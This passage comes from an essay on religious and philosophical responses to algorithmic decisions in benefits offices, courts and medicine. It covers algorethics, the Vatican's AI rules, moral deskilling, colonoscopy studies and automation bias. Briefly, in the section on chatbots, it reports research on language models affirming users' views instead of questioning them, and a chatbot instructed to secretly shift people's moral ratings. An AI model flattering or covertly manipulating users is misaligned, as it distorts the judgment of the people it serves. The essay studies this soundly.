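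When a program refers an uncertain case to an official, she may not know the answer either, even with enough time and quiet to think. Cox (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, a condition Cox calls normative uncertainty. Cox sees this as a reason to doubt the common argument that only human judges can give the explanations people are owed. Benanti partly agrees. He told his interviewers at the research institute that two doctors may propose different treatments without either being wrong, because several solutions can achieve the good that people are able to see at that moment.

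For patients this is usually tolerable because they can choose between the doctors, but the warehouse worker can't choose his official. If one official would pay him and another would not, referral has replaced a uniform rule with an outcome that depends on which official he gets. Written reasons would help, because a supervisor could compare how officials settle similar doubts, and the applicant could point to someone in his position who was paid.

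### One word for several things

Algorethics has come to mean more than having machines refer uncertain decisions to humans. Benanti's *The urgency of an algorethics* (2023), a speech to Jewish and Muslim leaders at the Vatican that January, does not mention machine uncertainty. He asks for "ethical guardrails" and argues that quality standards and transparency are not enough, since good design does not make a weapon less dangerous. The larger question, he says, is where people want technology to take them. Two years later he wrote that algorithms should be designed and used with a moral conscience, so that automated decisions do not discriminate. The Portuguese text of that article uses *consciência*, which can also mean awareness, and he presumably meant the designers'.

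All of this is compatible with his first proposal, but only referral is specific enough for an inspector to check. A company can claim to have guardrails and a sense of direction without changing its product.

The charge that companies adopt this vocabulary for their reputation resembles one that Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made against the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped to write. In *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 he called the process "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never permit, and he complained that the final text reduced these "red lines" to "critical concerns".

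Benanti told interviewers in 2020 that he was optimistic about the large companies. He said they are made up of people who need to feel that they are improving the world, and that they now call ethics essential, whereas they used to answer that they were doing business. But he conceded that launching petitions and expecting results doesn't work, and that someone has to watch over the social pact. He wanted ethics at least to knock on the doors of institutions and big companies, and added, "If someone opens them, then we'll see."

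The record of Microsoft, one of the first companies to sign the Rome Call, supports both sides. In September 2025 it withdrew some services from a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, which *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported was using its servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The company acted on a principle, which concern for reputation alone would not explain. But it acted only after journalists had published the story, and its president, Brad Smith, who had signed the Call, cited the ban on mass surveillance of civilians in the company's terms of service. Microsoft could enforce those terms by withdrawing services, while the pledge had no comparable penalty. For a seller of fraud-detection software, a comparable commitment would be to ship the program with referral switched on, publish its error rate on the cases it does not refer, and end the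 contract of any office that gives its officials two minutes per case.

### Laws, inspectors and a slower start

In his earlier interview, Benanti looked beyond software, asking for independent bodies to certify how organisations use these machines and for an answer on whether algorithms should remain black boxes protected by copyright. Leo XIV's proposals are mainly institutional. In §§106–108 of *Magnifica humanitas* he asks for legal frameworks, independent oversight, slower adoption and a role for affected communities. In chapter four he adds that decisions on credit, hiring and access to services must be understandable, contestable and subject to oversight.

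Independent oversight would deal with the director who lowers the threshold. If an outside inspector had to approve the figure and could read from the log how long each file stayed open, she could no longer save staff time at the expense of applicants' rent without being noticed. She could still do it unnoticed if she controlled the inspector's budget or access, which is presumably why Leo wants the oversight to be independent.

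A slower pace gives the office time to test the program. It could run the program for six months beside officials who can't see its output, then compare both sets of results with a careful review of a sample. This would show how often the program is wrong, on which applicants, and whether officials catch those errors. Of the religious proposals, this comes closest to meeting Green's demand for evidence before adoption. But if the program is good, applicants wait six months longer for quicker and more accurate payments, and anyone who urges patience should take that delay into account.

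Contestability involves the person who has the missing information. The official may never open the folder, but the warehouse worker knows that his employer reported two months as one, and he can send his payslips if the letter mentions the mismatch.

The European right to contest an automated decision covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Leo's wording has no such limit, so a bank could not avoid it by adding a clerk who just clicks to approve.

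A right of appeal still helps only those who use it. Cigna's expectations about its patients suggest that they may be few, and they would probably be those with the most time, education or help. Legislators could improve on this by changing what happens when nobody acts. Under the office's five-day rule, a claim was refused if the official did not respond. A law could instead require the office to pay a claim unless an official writes down, within a set time, a reason that refers to the applicant's own documents, and to let the applicant reply before any refusal takes effect. Paying would then be the easiest option for a busy official. Fraudsters would also benefit, so the office would have to accept some losses or hire more staff.

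A limit on the number of files each official handles would address officials' lack of time more directly than anything Benanti or Leo proposes for decisions about benefits or credit. Perhaps they leave it out because it is too detailed for a pope or a philosopher of technology. Without some such limit, a right to "oversight" adds to officials' duties without giving them more time.

### Power at the lowest competent level

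Leo's request for community involvement rests on subsidiarity, which the encyclical treats as a principle of Catholic social teaching, alongside the common good, solidarity and social justice. Pius XI gave subsidiarity its classic form in 1931, in *Quadragesimo anno*. It requires larger bodies to let smaller ones do what they can, and also to help them. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning aid.

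Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* reproduces §108, in which Leo applies this to AI. He says that communities and the organisations between citizen and state must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere", and must be able to contribute to discernment as well as oversight. Discernment comes before a decision, so the panel of tenants who may only inspect refusals that have already been made would not satisfy him.

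Subsidiarity would give the local office and the people it serves the power to reject an input, move the cut-off, change the screen or switch the program off. They know things that the software company doesn't. A tenants' adviser in a town with a large warehouse knows that the warehouse's payroll department makes mistakes every spring, and she would have objected to scoring irregular wages as suspicious before the program refused anyone. The official would also benefit, because she could report a bad pattern to people with the authority to act on it.

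Amsterdam came close to testing this with Smart Check, a program the city developed to select welfare applications for its staff to investigate. The city consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the council opposed the project itself, not only its biases. The city still ran a trial on real applications in 2023. New biases appeared, the program did not perform as hoped, and the city abandoned it that November. The residents had been right, but the city stopped the program because of the trial, not their objection. Under Leo's principle, their objection should have counted as more than advice.

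The principle itself limits local power, because it gives decisions to the lowest *competent* level, and a local office may see too few cases to detect some faults. Suppose 10 per cent of the program's refusals are wrong for most applicants, but 20 per cent are wrong for people who work irregular shifts. An office that refuses 15 shift workers a month would expect three mistakes among them instead of one or two. But even if the program treated shift workers like everyone else, chance alone would produce three or more mistakes in nearly one month out of five, so the office would learn little. A national inspector with 3,000 such refusals would see about 600 mistakes instead of 300, and could be sure that the difference was not due to chance. She would also have a better chance than a town council of making the company hand over its data.

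Local people can be prejudiced too, and a neighbourhood panel with power over the cut-off might use it against newcomers. A sensible application of subsidiarity would therefore have the state set a minimum standard for every locality, search for patterns and lend technical staff. The local office and its applicants would decide whether to use the program and on what terms. On this reading, Leo's demands for legal frameworks and for community participation are compatible.

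### The Vatican's rules for itself

Religious bodies also run courts, clinics and personnel offices, and some have written rules for their own use of AI. Vatican City State responded to Francis's call for sound policies by issuing guidelines by decree, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The Good Newsroom's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place* describes a 13-page text containing general principles, rules for certain offices, and prohibitions, including one on AI that causes discrimination.

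The strictest rule applies to judges. According to USCCB's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place*, the state's courts may use AI only to organise and simplify their research and work. Interpreting the law, analysing a case's facts and evidence, and deciding on a sentence or other measures are "reserved exclusively" for the magistrate.

This goes beyond requiring a human decision. A program that estimated whether a prisoner would reoffend would be analysing facts about him, so a Vatican judge presumably could not receive the kind of score that worried Francis, even as advice, and therefore could not defer to it. The Latter-day Saints take the same approach when they tell local leaders not to rely on AI for advice on sensitive matters. The drawback is that the judge also loses any help the program would have given, including a warning that she treats one group more harshly than another.

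Organising a case can shape its outcome, which weakens the boundary. If a program condenses a 400-page file to five pages, it selects the evidence that the judge will probably remember. A prisoner's job offer might be on page 312 but not in the summary. The rule would need a second rule alongside it, perhaps requiring the judge to read the original of anything she relies on and allowing the defence to see the summary.

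The rule on personnel is weaker. Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* quotes the clause, under which AI "must not limit the decision-making power" of those who organise and coordinate the state's staff. This protects managers, but if a manager dismisses the ten lowest-ranked gardeners on a program's list, the clause gives the gardeners no ground for complaint, because she kept her power to decide and chose not to use it. Patients are better protected in one respect, since the Vatican's health service must tell them about the use of AI in their care, so they can at least ask questions.

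Omnes, a Catholic magazine, reports that only "the person" who carries out an administrative procedure remains responsible for it. Naming that person clearly prevents an official from blaming the software. But *Antiqua et nova*, published the month the decree took effect, spreads responsibility more widely. In the benefits office, the state's rule would put the blame on the woman with two minutes, as Elish's work on accidents would predict, and spare the director and the company.

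A commission is responsible for supervision, and one of its main tasks is to draft the laws and regulations that will implement the guidelines. Fifteen days after the guidelines took effect, Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* noted that these were still to come. According to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Sister Raffaella Petrini, who heads the state's administration, named the commission's five members, including officials from the state's legal office, its telecommunications and information systems directorate, and its security and civil protection directorate.

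The commission's members know the systems, and a state with fewer than a thousand residents can't easily staff a separate regulator. But the information systems directorate is likely to run much of the software that the commission supervises, and the security directorate is a likely user of facial recognition cameras. If a camera wrongly flagged a museum guard as an intruder, his complaint would go to a body that includes colleagues of the people who installed it. Leo's encyclical, written more than a year after the decree took effect, calls for independent oversight. The Vatican could meet that standard by adding outsiders to the commission, such as a data protection judge from another country or a representative of its own employees.

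## Whether relying on AI advice weakens moral judgment

Most proposals for making human oversight meaningful assume that an official with enough time, information and authority will judge well. Some philosophers and religious writers doubt that she will still judge well after years of working with a good program. Their worry applies even if she examines every case, makes up her own mind instead of rubber-stamping the program's advice, and receives correct advice.

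Suppose the benefits office has corrected its earlier faults. The official has 14 minutes per file and can overrule the program without anyone's permission. The program now writes a short, accurate opinion on each hard case instead of giving only a score. One opinion might address whether a tenant should lose his home over a late document. She checks each opinion against the folder and usually agrees. After five years she has made thousands of sound decisions but has rarely had to work out a hard one herself. Then a flood destroys much of the town's paperwork, the program has no comparable past cases, and she has to decide the claims alone.

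### Judgment as a habit

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building. He also thought that a young person could excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom, which takes long experience of particular situations. If he was right, advice that saves an official the effort of judging also deprives her of practice, so she becomes less able to decide without help even though she still makes each decision.

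Aquinas took the argument further in the *Summa Theologiae*. He wrote that when someone does a good deed on another person's counsel instead of his own, the act is not yet quite perfect, because his own reason did not direct it. He also held that people can lose a habit merely by not using it. When they stop exercising their habits of mind, stray imaginings arise and they become less fit to judge rightly. On this account, the official could lose some of her prudence without doing anything wrong.

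He did not conclude that people should refuse advice, since he thought that nobody is self-sufficient in matters of prudence. He also thought that even people who need guidance can know that they need it and can tell good counsel from bad. By this minimum standard, an official who relies on the program's opinions may still be prudent if she keeps the ability to recognise a bad one.

In *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV warns that relying on AI can weaken people's own judgment (§100) and says that people need to learn when not to use it (§140). The Vatican had already complained in a 2025 note that many programs give students answers instead of prompting them to look for their own. Knowing when to put a tool aside itself takes prudent judgment, so if §100 is right, the people who rely most on AI may be the least able to follow §140. This is a reason to teach people early when not to use AI.

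In *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022), the Catholic theologian Paul Scherz applies the same tradition to risk, drawing on Christian thinking about prudence to criticise how far calculations of risk now guide people's choices. In Francis's example of the prisoner, a judge who has used risk scores for years might get into the habit of asking only how likely a man is to reoffend, and stop asking what he would need to avoid it.

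### Vallor's moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor named this worry "moral deskilling." In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) borrowed the idea of deskilling from sociologists of work, who had studied how twentieth-century automation made the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans less valuable. The same machines also created a need for new skills in engineering and office work, and Vallor argued that information technology could have equally mixed effects on moral skills. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center of Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution, applies her idea to AI. He expects people who delegate decisions to AI to lose skill at moral decisions through lack of practice, unless they work to prevent it.

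Vallor told the University of Notre Dame's Tech Ethics Lab that new technologies interest her because they transform people's habits, and habits shape character. Her article uses examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. For instance, an officer whose weapons choose their own targets has fewer chances to practise restraint, and a family whose robot keeps a confused grandfather company gets less practice at patience.

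She treats moral skills as necessary for practical wisdom and good character, but this doesn't mean that skilled people are always good, since a swindler may read people's feelings very well. She also thinks technology could improve moral skills, although she saw little in the market or the wider culture pushing it that way. In the summary of a lecture at the University of Oslo, she asks whether AI should be humane towards people or help them become more humane. The benefits program in the example is humane if its opinions are kind and accurate, but it may not help people become more humane.

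The comparison with factory work is imperfect. A machinist practises his trade only at work, so a machine that takes over the lathe can end his practice altogether. The official makes moral judgments all day, about her children, her colleagues and a neighbour who borrows money, so one program at work removes only part of her practice. A chatbot that she also consults about the children and the neighbour could remove much more. Vallor's argument therefore applies more strongly to general-purpose assistants than to the single-purpose software covered in most religious documents.

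Practice can also make people worse. Aristotle observed that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre players. An official who has judged alone for 30 years, with nobody telling her when she was wrong, may have been practising a prejudice against people with irregular wages. If a program's advice made her notice this, it would improve her judgment. The virtue argument is therefore strongest when the person who loses practice had been judging well.

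### A worse judge and better decisions

The applicants may not care whether the official is losing her skill. Suppose the program's advice is right 95 per cent of the time, while the official alone would be right 85 per cent of the time. The program gives no advice on 10 of every 100 files, and she follows it on the other 90. If she keeps all her skill, she gets 94 of the 100 right. If her accuracy on unaided files falls to 60 per cent, she gets 91.5 right. Applicants as a group still do better than when she worked alone, even though her own judgment is much worse.

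Wrong decisions rise from 1.5 to 4 among the applicants in the 10 unaided files, who are probably the people with unusual lives, like the flood victims. Most applicants gain at the expense of these few, whose cases the program does not cover.

The official's skill also protects other people. If the program's accuracy dropped from 95 to 75 per cent after an update, an official who could still judge well might notice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that designers rely on the operator to step in when the machine fails but take away the daily work that would have taught her how. Religious bodies that rely on a human to make the final decision have the same problem, because this safeguard depends on a skill that people no longer practise once they use the program.

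Neither reply depends on theology. The specifically religious claim is that judging well is part of a good human life, so the official loses something even if no applicant does. This is not very persuasive in a benefits office, which exists to pay people their rent, not to improve its staff. It is more persuasive in private life, where people are not providing a public service. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. If a chatbot always tells her what to do and is always right, her father may be well cared for, but she will not have learned to weigh what she owes him.

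### Skill loss among doctors

Most of the direct evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which he finds at least one adenoma. AI programs now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI program in late 2021. The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. Chance would rarely produce a drop of six points, and the drop remained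 after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found eight cancers after the introduction, compared with six before.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified this as the only direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. The study has serious limits. It was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, notes that it does not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that other factors might explain the result. Workload is one possibility.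 The researchers counted 795 colonoscopies before the program arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI, not including the first 100 at each centre. Doctors doing about three-quarters more examinations may have been tired or rushed.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

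| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the program's help. Afterwards, their rate was no different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for the patients they saw. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. But the trial was small enough to miss a real decline. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

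The two studies also tested different situations, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the program, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and worked without it on others. A Polish doctor who expected boxes to appear on the screen might have searched less carefully when none did, without having lost the ability to search. Zhou cites an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when a detection program was in use. If the Polish result reflects reduced attention rather than lost ability, it may be easier to reverse.

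Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. With so few doctors, one unusually gifted trainee could have produced that result.

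### Sums, passages and puzzles

Randomised experiments with language models offer better evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people who worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those given an AI assistant did better at first. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed it, and these people then did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

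The giving up is especially relevant to moral judgment. The hard part of the warehouse worker's file was to keep looking until the income and the tax filing made sense, more than doing the arithmetic. But a quarter of an hour is too short to show that anyone has lost a skill. People who have just lost a helpful tool may give up because they are annoyed or not yet used to working alone, and either effect could wear off by the next day.

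*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with a simulated assistant, in which the researchers varied the cost of asking for help. Participants asked for more help when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was removed, particularly if they had done less of their own reasoning while it was available. However, participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may be because weaker puzzlers asked more often.

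Critical thinking is harder to test than puzzle-solving, and much of the research on it relies on self-reports. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those who trusted the tool more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more of it. A survey like this can't show whether trust reduces critical thinking or people who dislike checking things are quicker to trust the tool.

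The design of the assistant seems to matter. The paper on persistence cites an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A tutoring version that supported the students' own working reduced the harm but did not remove it. Religious teachers are familiar with the difference between giving someone an answer and helping them find one.

### Confessors, rabbis and chatbots

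Religious traditions have long offered people moral advice, and they generally expect it to improve people's judgment. A Catholic confesses to a priest who may question him about his motives, a Jew brings a legal question to a rabbi, and many Christians meet a spiritual director every month or so to talk about prayer and difficult choices. If taking advice in itself weakened moral judgment, these practices would have been weakening it for centuries.

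Good guides avoid replacing the other person's judgment. In the sixteenth century, Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, instructed people guiding others through his *Spiritual Exercises* to stay in the middle, like the pointer of a balance, without pushing the person towards any choice, and to let God deal with that person directly. Jewish students traditionally study in pairs and argue over a text, so each has to defend a reading against a partner who is trying to refute it.

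Religious guides give orders as well as advice. In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori, now the patron saint of confessors, advised people with scruples, who see sin in everything they do, to obey their confessor even against their own anxious conscience. He meant this as a remedy for people whose judgment was already failing them. Other guides have demanded obedience for bad reasons and kept people dependent for years, and a guide, unlike a chatbot, can threaten people with the loss of their community.

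*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that people follow machines more readily than human advisers. In May 2023, the researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Each participant first read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022. Some learned it came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a "moral advisor". The percentages show how many thought it right to push the stranger.

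| Adviser named | Advice given | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

The advice moved people by at least 40 points in every condition, and neither the reasons nor the adviser's name made a significant difference. An earlier experiment by the same group produced similar figures. Krügel and his colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that lets them escape a dilemma. This is nearly the opposite of the docility Aquinas praised, since a docile person tries to learn from counsel and to tell good counsel from bad.

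The experiment is a poor guide to current chatbots, because ChatGPT had already stopped taking sides on this dilemma by the time the paper appeared. It is an even poorer guide to confessors, because the "moral advisor" was only a label on a few sentences, so participants had no advisor who could answer their objections or later ask how things had turned out.

That continuing relationship is probably the main difference between a good spiritual guide and a chatbot. A guide who has known someone for six years can tell him that he has made this excuse before, or refuse to answer because she thinks he already knows what to do. Chatbots tend to do the reverse. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models affirmed users' perspectives instead of questioning them, and in which some users rated a model's moral advice as at least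 as trustworthy as a person's. The paper also reports experiments that kept a moral conflict the same but changed how the narrator told it or how the model was asked for a verdict. In many cases, how the task was posed affected whether the model blamed or excused the narrator.

A user can steer a chatbot toward the answer he wants without meaning to. If a man asks whether he may stop visiting his difficult brother and dislikes the answer, he can describe the brother a little less kindly and ask again. The Talmud has a rule against a similar temptation with human advisers, under which someone who has received a strict answer from one sage should not go to another for a lenient one. The rule works only if people feel bound by it, but it at least identifies shopping for a lenient answer as a fault.

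Ease of access also matters. A person who meets with a director once a month has to judge for himself for about 29 days and then account for what he did. A chatbot is always available and takes almost no effort to ask. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for help more often when it cost less, which suggests that the inconvenience of consulting a busy priest may benefit the penitent.

Designers could copy some of these features. A chatbot could ask the woman with the ageing father what she thinks he would want before it offers a view, remind her of a promise she mentioned in March, and leave the decision to her. In §198 of his encyclical, Leo XIV forbids handing lethal decisions to machines but also allows that well-designed systems may help people listen to their consciences. However, companies earn more when users keep coming back, which makes it harder for them to copy the way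 a good spiritual director tries to make herself less necessary.

A chatbot could not set an example through its own life, as a human guide can. Aristotle's students learned practical wisdom partly by watching people who had it, and someone who doubts a rabbi's advice to be patient can look at how he treats his own family and creditors. Good advice may not require such an example, since a doctor who smokes can rightly tell patients to stop. The example matters more for learning to act on the advice, because a person who watches the rabbi deal with a creditor sees how patience works in practice.

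### Chatbots that change moral views

More recent experiments let people converse with chatbots instead of reading a fixed answer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from rules that forbid certain acts (deontology), and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

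The researchers measured each person's leanings with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so utilitarianism and deontology conflict. In the other ten it does not, and both theories reject it. Let C be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree, and I the share she rejects when they conflict. In the standard version of the method, her utilitarian inclination is U = C − I, and her deontological inclination is D = I ÷ (1 − U). Someone who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

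Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The deontological difference had shrunk by about 40%, which is more than the "slight" decay Lyu and his colleagues describe. People judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier answers rather than changed their outlook.

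The second experiment partly addresses this. It involved 274 Americans, some of whom did not talk to a chatbot. All participants also rated 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and surveillance. The rule-based chatbot had not discussed these policies, but it strengthened people's deontological inclination, and that shift was associated with less willingness to vote for each of them. The researchers suggest that people who fear breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect on willingness to vote for the policies.

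Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot instructed to persuade. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

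Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. For the 26 who also had ratings that it had tried to raise, those ratings had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Ratings of the neutral cases hardly changed. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. The researchers report further analyses that rule out this explanation. The neutral cases can't rule it out, because their average was close to the middle from the start. The researchers also infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people might notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever made it.

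These experiments show that a chatbot can change what people judge to be right, at least for a few weeks, but not that it makes them worse at judging. Someone whose U rises from 0.4 to 0.6 has moved closer to one theory, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the theory is true. A bishop might welcome a chatbot that made people more reluctant to harm the innocent, but Vallor could still ask whether those people could recognise such a harm in a case the chatbot had not discussed.

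### A test of moral skill

No published study appears to have measured whether people's moral skill declines as they rely on AI advice over months or years. The colonoscopy studies measured skill over time, but only at spotting growths on a screen. The chatbot experiments dealt with morality but measured opinions rather than moral skill. The evidence therefore supports only a reasonable suspicion that Leo's §100 is right.

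Researchers have begun to develop measures of moral skill. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people rated the moral skill shown in answers that six language models and people without training in philosophy gave to 12 short moral cases. The researchers also asked whether it matters if the description of a case already points out its morally relevant features. This should matter a great deal for deskilling, because the benefits official can easily say that a disabled applicant deserves the higher payment once someone mentions the disability, but she might lose the skill of knowing to look for it on page four.

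A study could settle the matter by randomly assigning new officials to three groups. The first would work without AI. The second would see an AI program's opinion as soon as they opened a file. The third would write down their own decision and reasons before seeing the program's opinion. After a year, and again three months after the office removed the program, all the officials would judge 20 invented files without help. Each file would have a decisive fact buried in it. Raters who did not know each official's group would score whether the official noticed the fact, how much weight they gave it and whether they saw what information was missing.

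Suppose unaided officials notice the decisive fact in 60 per cent of files, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent. They would need about 384 judgments per group if each were independent. But one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. If each official judges 20 files, with a moderate correlation of 0.2 among those judgments, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many, which is about 1,840 judgments, or 92 officials per group. To detect a fall of only five points, they would need about 370 officials per group, far more than the 13 and 19 doctors in the colonoscopy studies.

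The raters would disagree about some verdicts, since a Catholic and a utilitarian may weigh the same fact differently. They would agree more often about whether an official had noticed the fact, so the study should rely mainly on those ratings. The ratings would still miss part of what Aquinas meant by prudence, whose chief act is to command what one has judged right. An official may see that a refusal is unjust and sign it anyway because her supervisor wants the backlog cleared. To test for this, the researchers would have to put her under pressure, for example by having a supervisor recommend the wrong result.

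If the second group declined and the third did not, offices could keep the program but have officials decide first and look at the advice afterwards. That would also give §140 a practical meaning, because people would know when not to use AI. If both groups declined, officials might need occasional days without the program, just as pilots practise flying by hand. If neither did, religious writers would have to base their objection to constant advice on the claim that judging for oneself is good in itself.

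## Whether human reviewers correct the machine's errors

A benefits official can be a poor check on the fraud program even if she has lost none of her skill. To improve on its results, she must overturn its wrong recommendations and accept the correct ones, and she can fail at either. Those who defend leaving the final decision to a human expect an attentive official to do both well enough, while critics such as Ben Green doubt it. Researchers have studied the question in hospitals, courts and online experiments. Most of the programs they tested were far weaker than today's, but experiments with language models have so far produced similar results.

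### Accepting wrong advice

A 2023 experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues provides some of the clearest figures on deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

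| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the very experienced radiologists rated only five or six of the 12 misleading cases correctly. The table somewhat overstates the harm because it compares wrong advice with right advice, which presumably helped, rather than with no advice.

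A program that is wrong three times in ten is also unrealistic, since few hospitals would keep it. But a more reliable program may be harder to review. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. An official using a program that is usually right is in much the same position when she reaches the 190th of her 210 files.

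Real systems have misled doctors too. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received drugs they did not need in 10 per cent of cases.

Other research is less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs, perhaps because they had a reason to check. An official who cares about her applicants has such a reason, but the radiologists presumably had one too.

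Low overall error rates can also hide deference to the machine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with the help of a program for diagnosing lung disease. They corrected a mistake of their own in 477 readings and adopted a harmful wrong answer from the program in only 12, or 0.2 per cent. That rate is low mainly because the program was wrong in only 120 readings. Pathologists adopted its wrong answer in about one in ten of those.

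### Rejecting good advice

American judges who receive risk scores often make the opposite mistake. In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began using a score for nonviolent offenders' risk of reoffending, along with a recommendation to keep low scorers out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders with scores just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, so it did influence judges. Yet judges followed it for fewer than half of the people who received it. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

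Much of the disagreement was about age. Young offenders received high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the program, young offenders' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it rose by only 4. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young offenders' sentences. If these judges were evaluated only on prediction, their leniency would count as a mistake.

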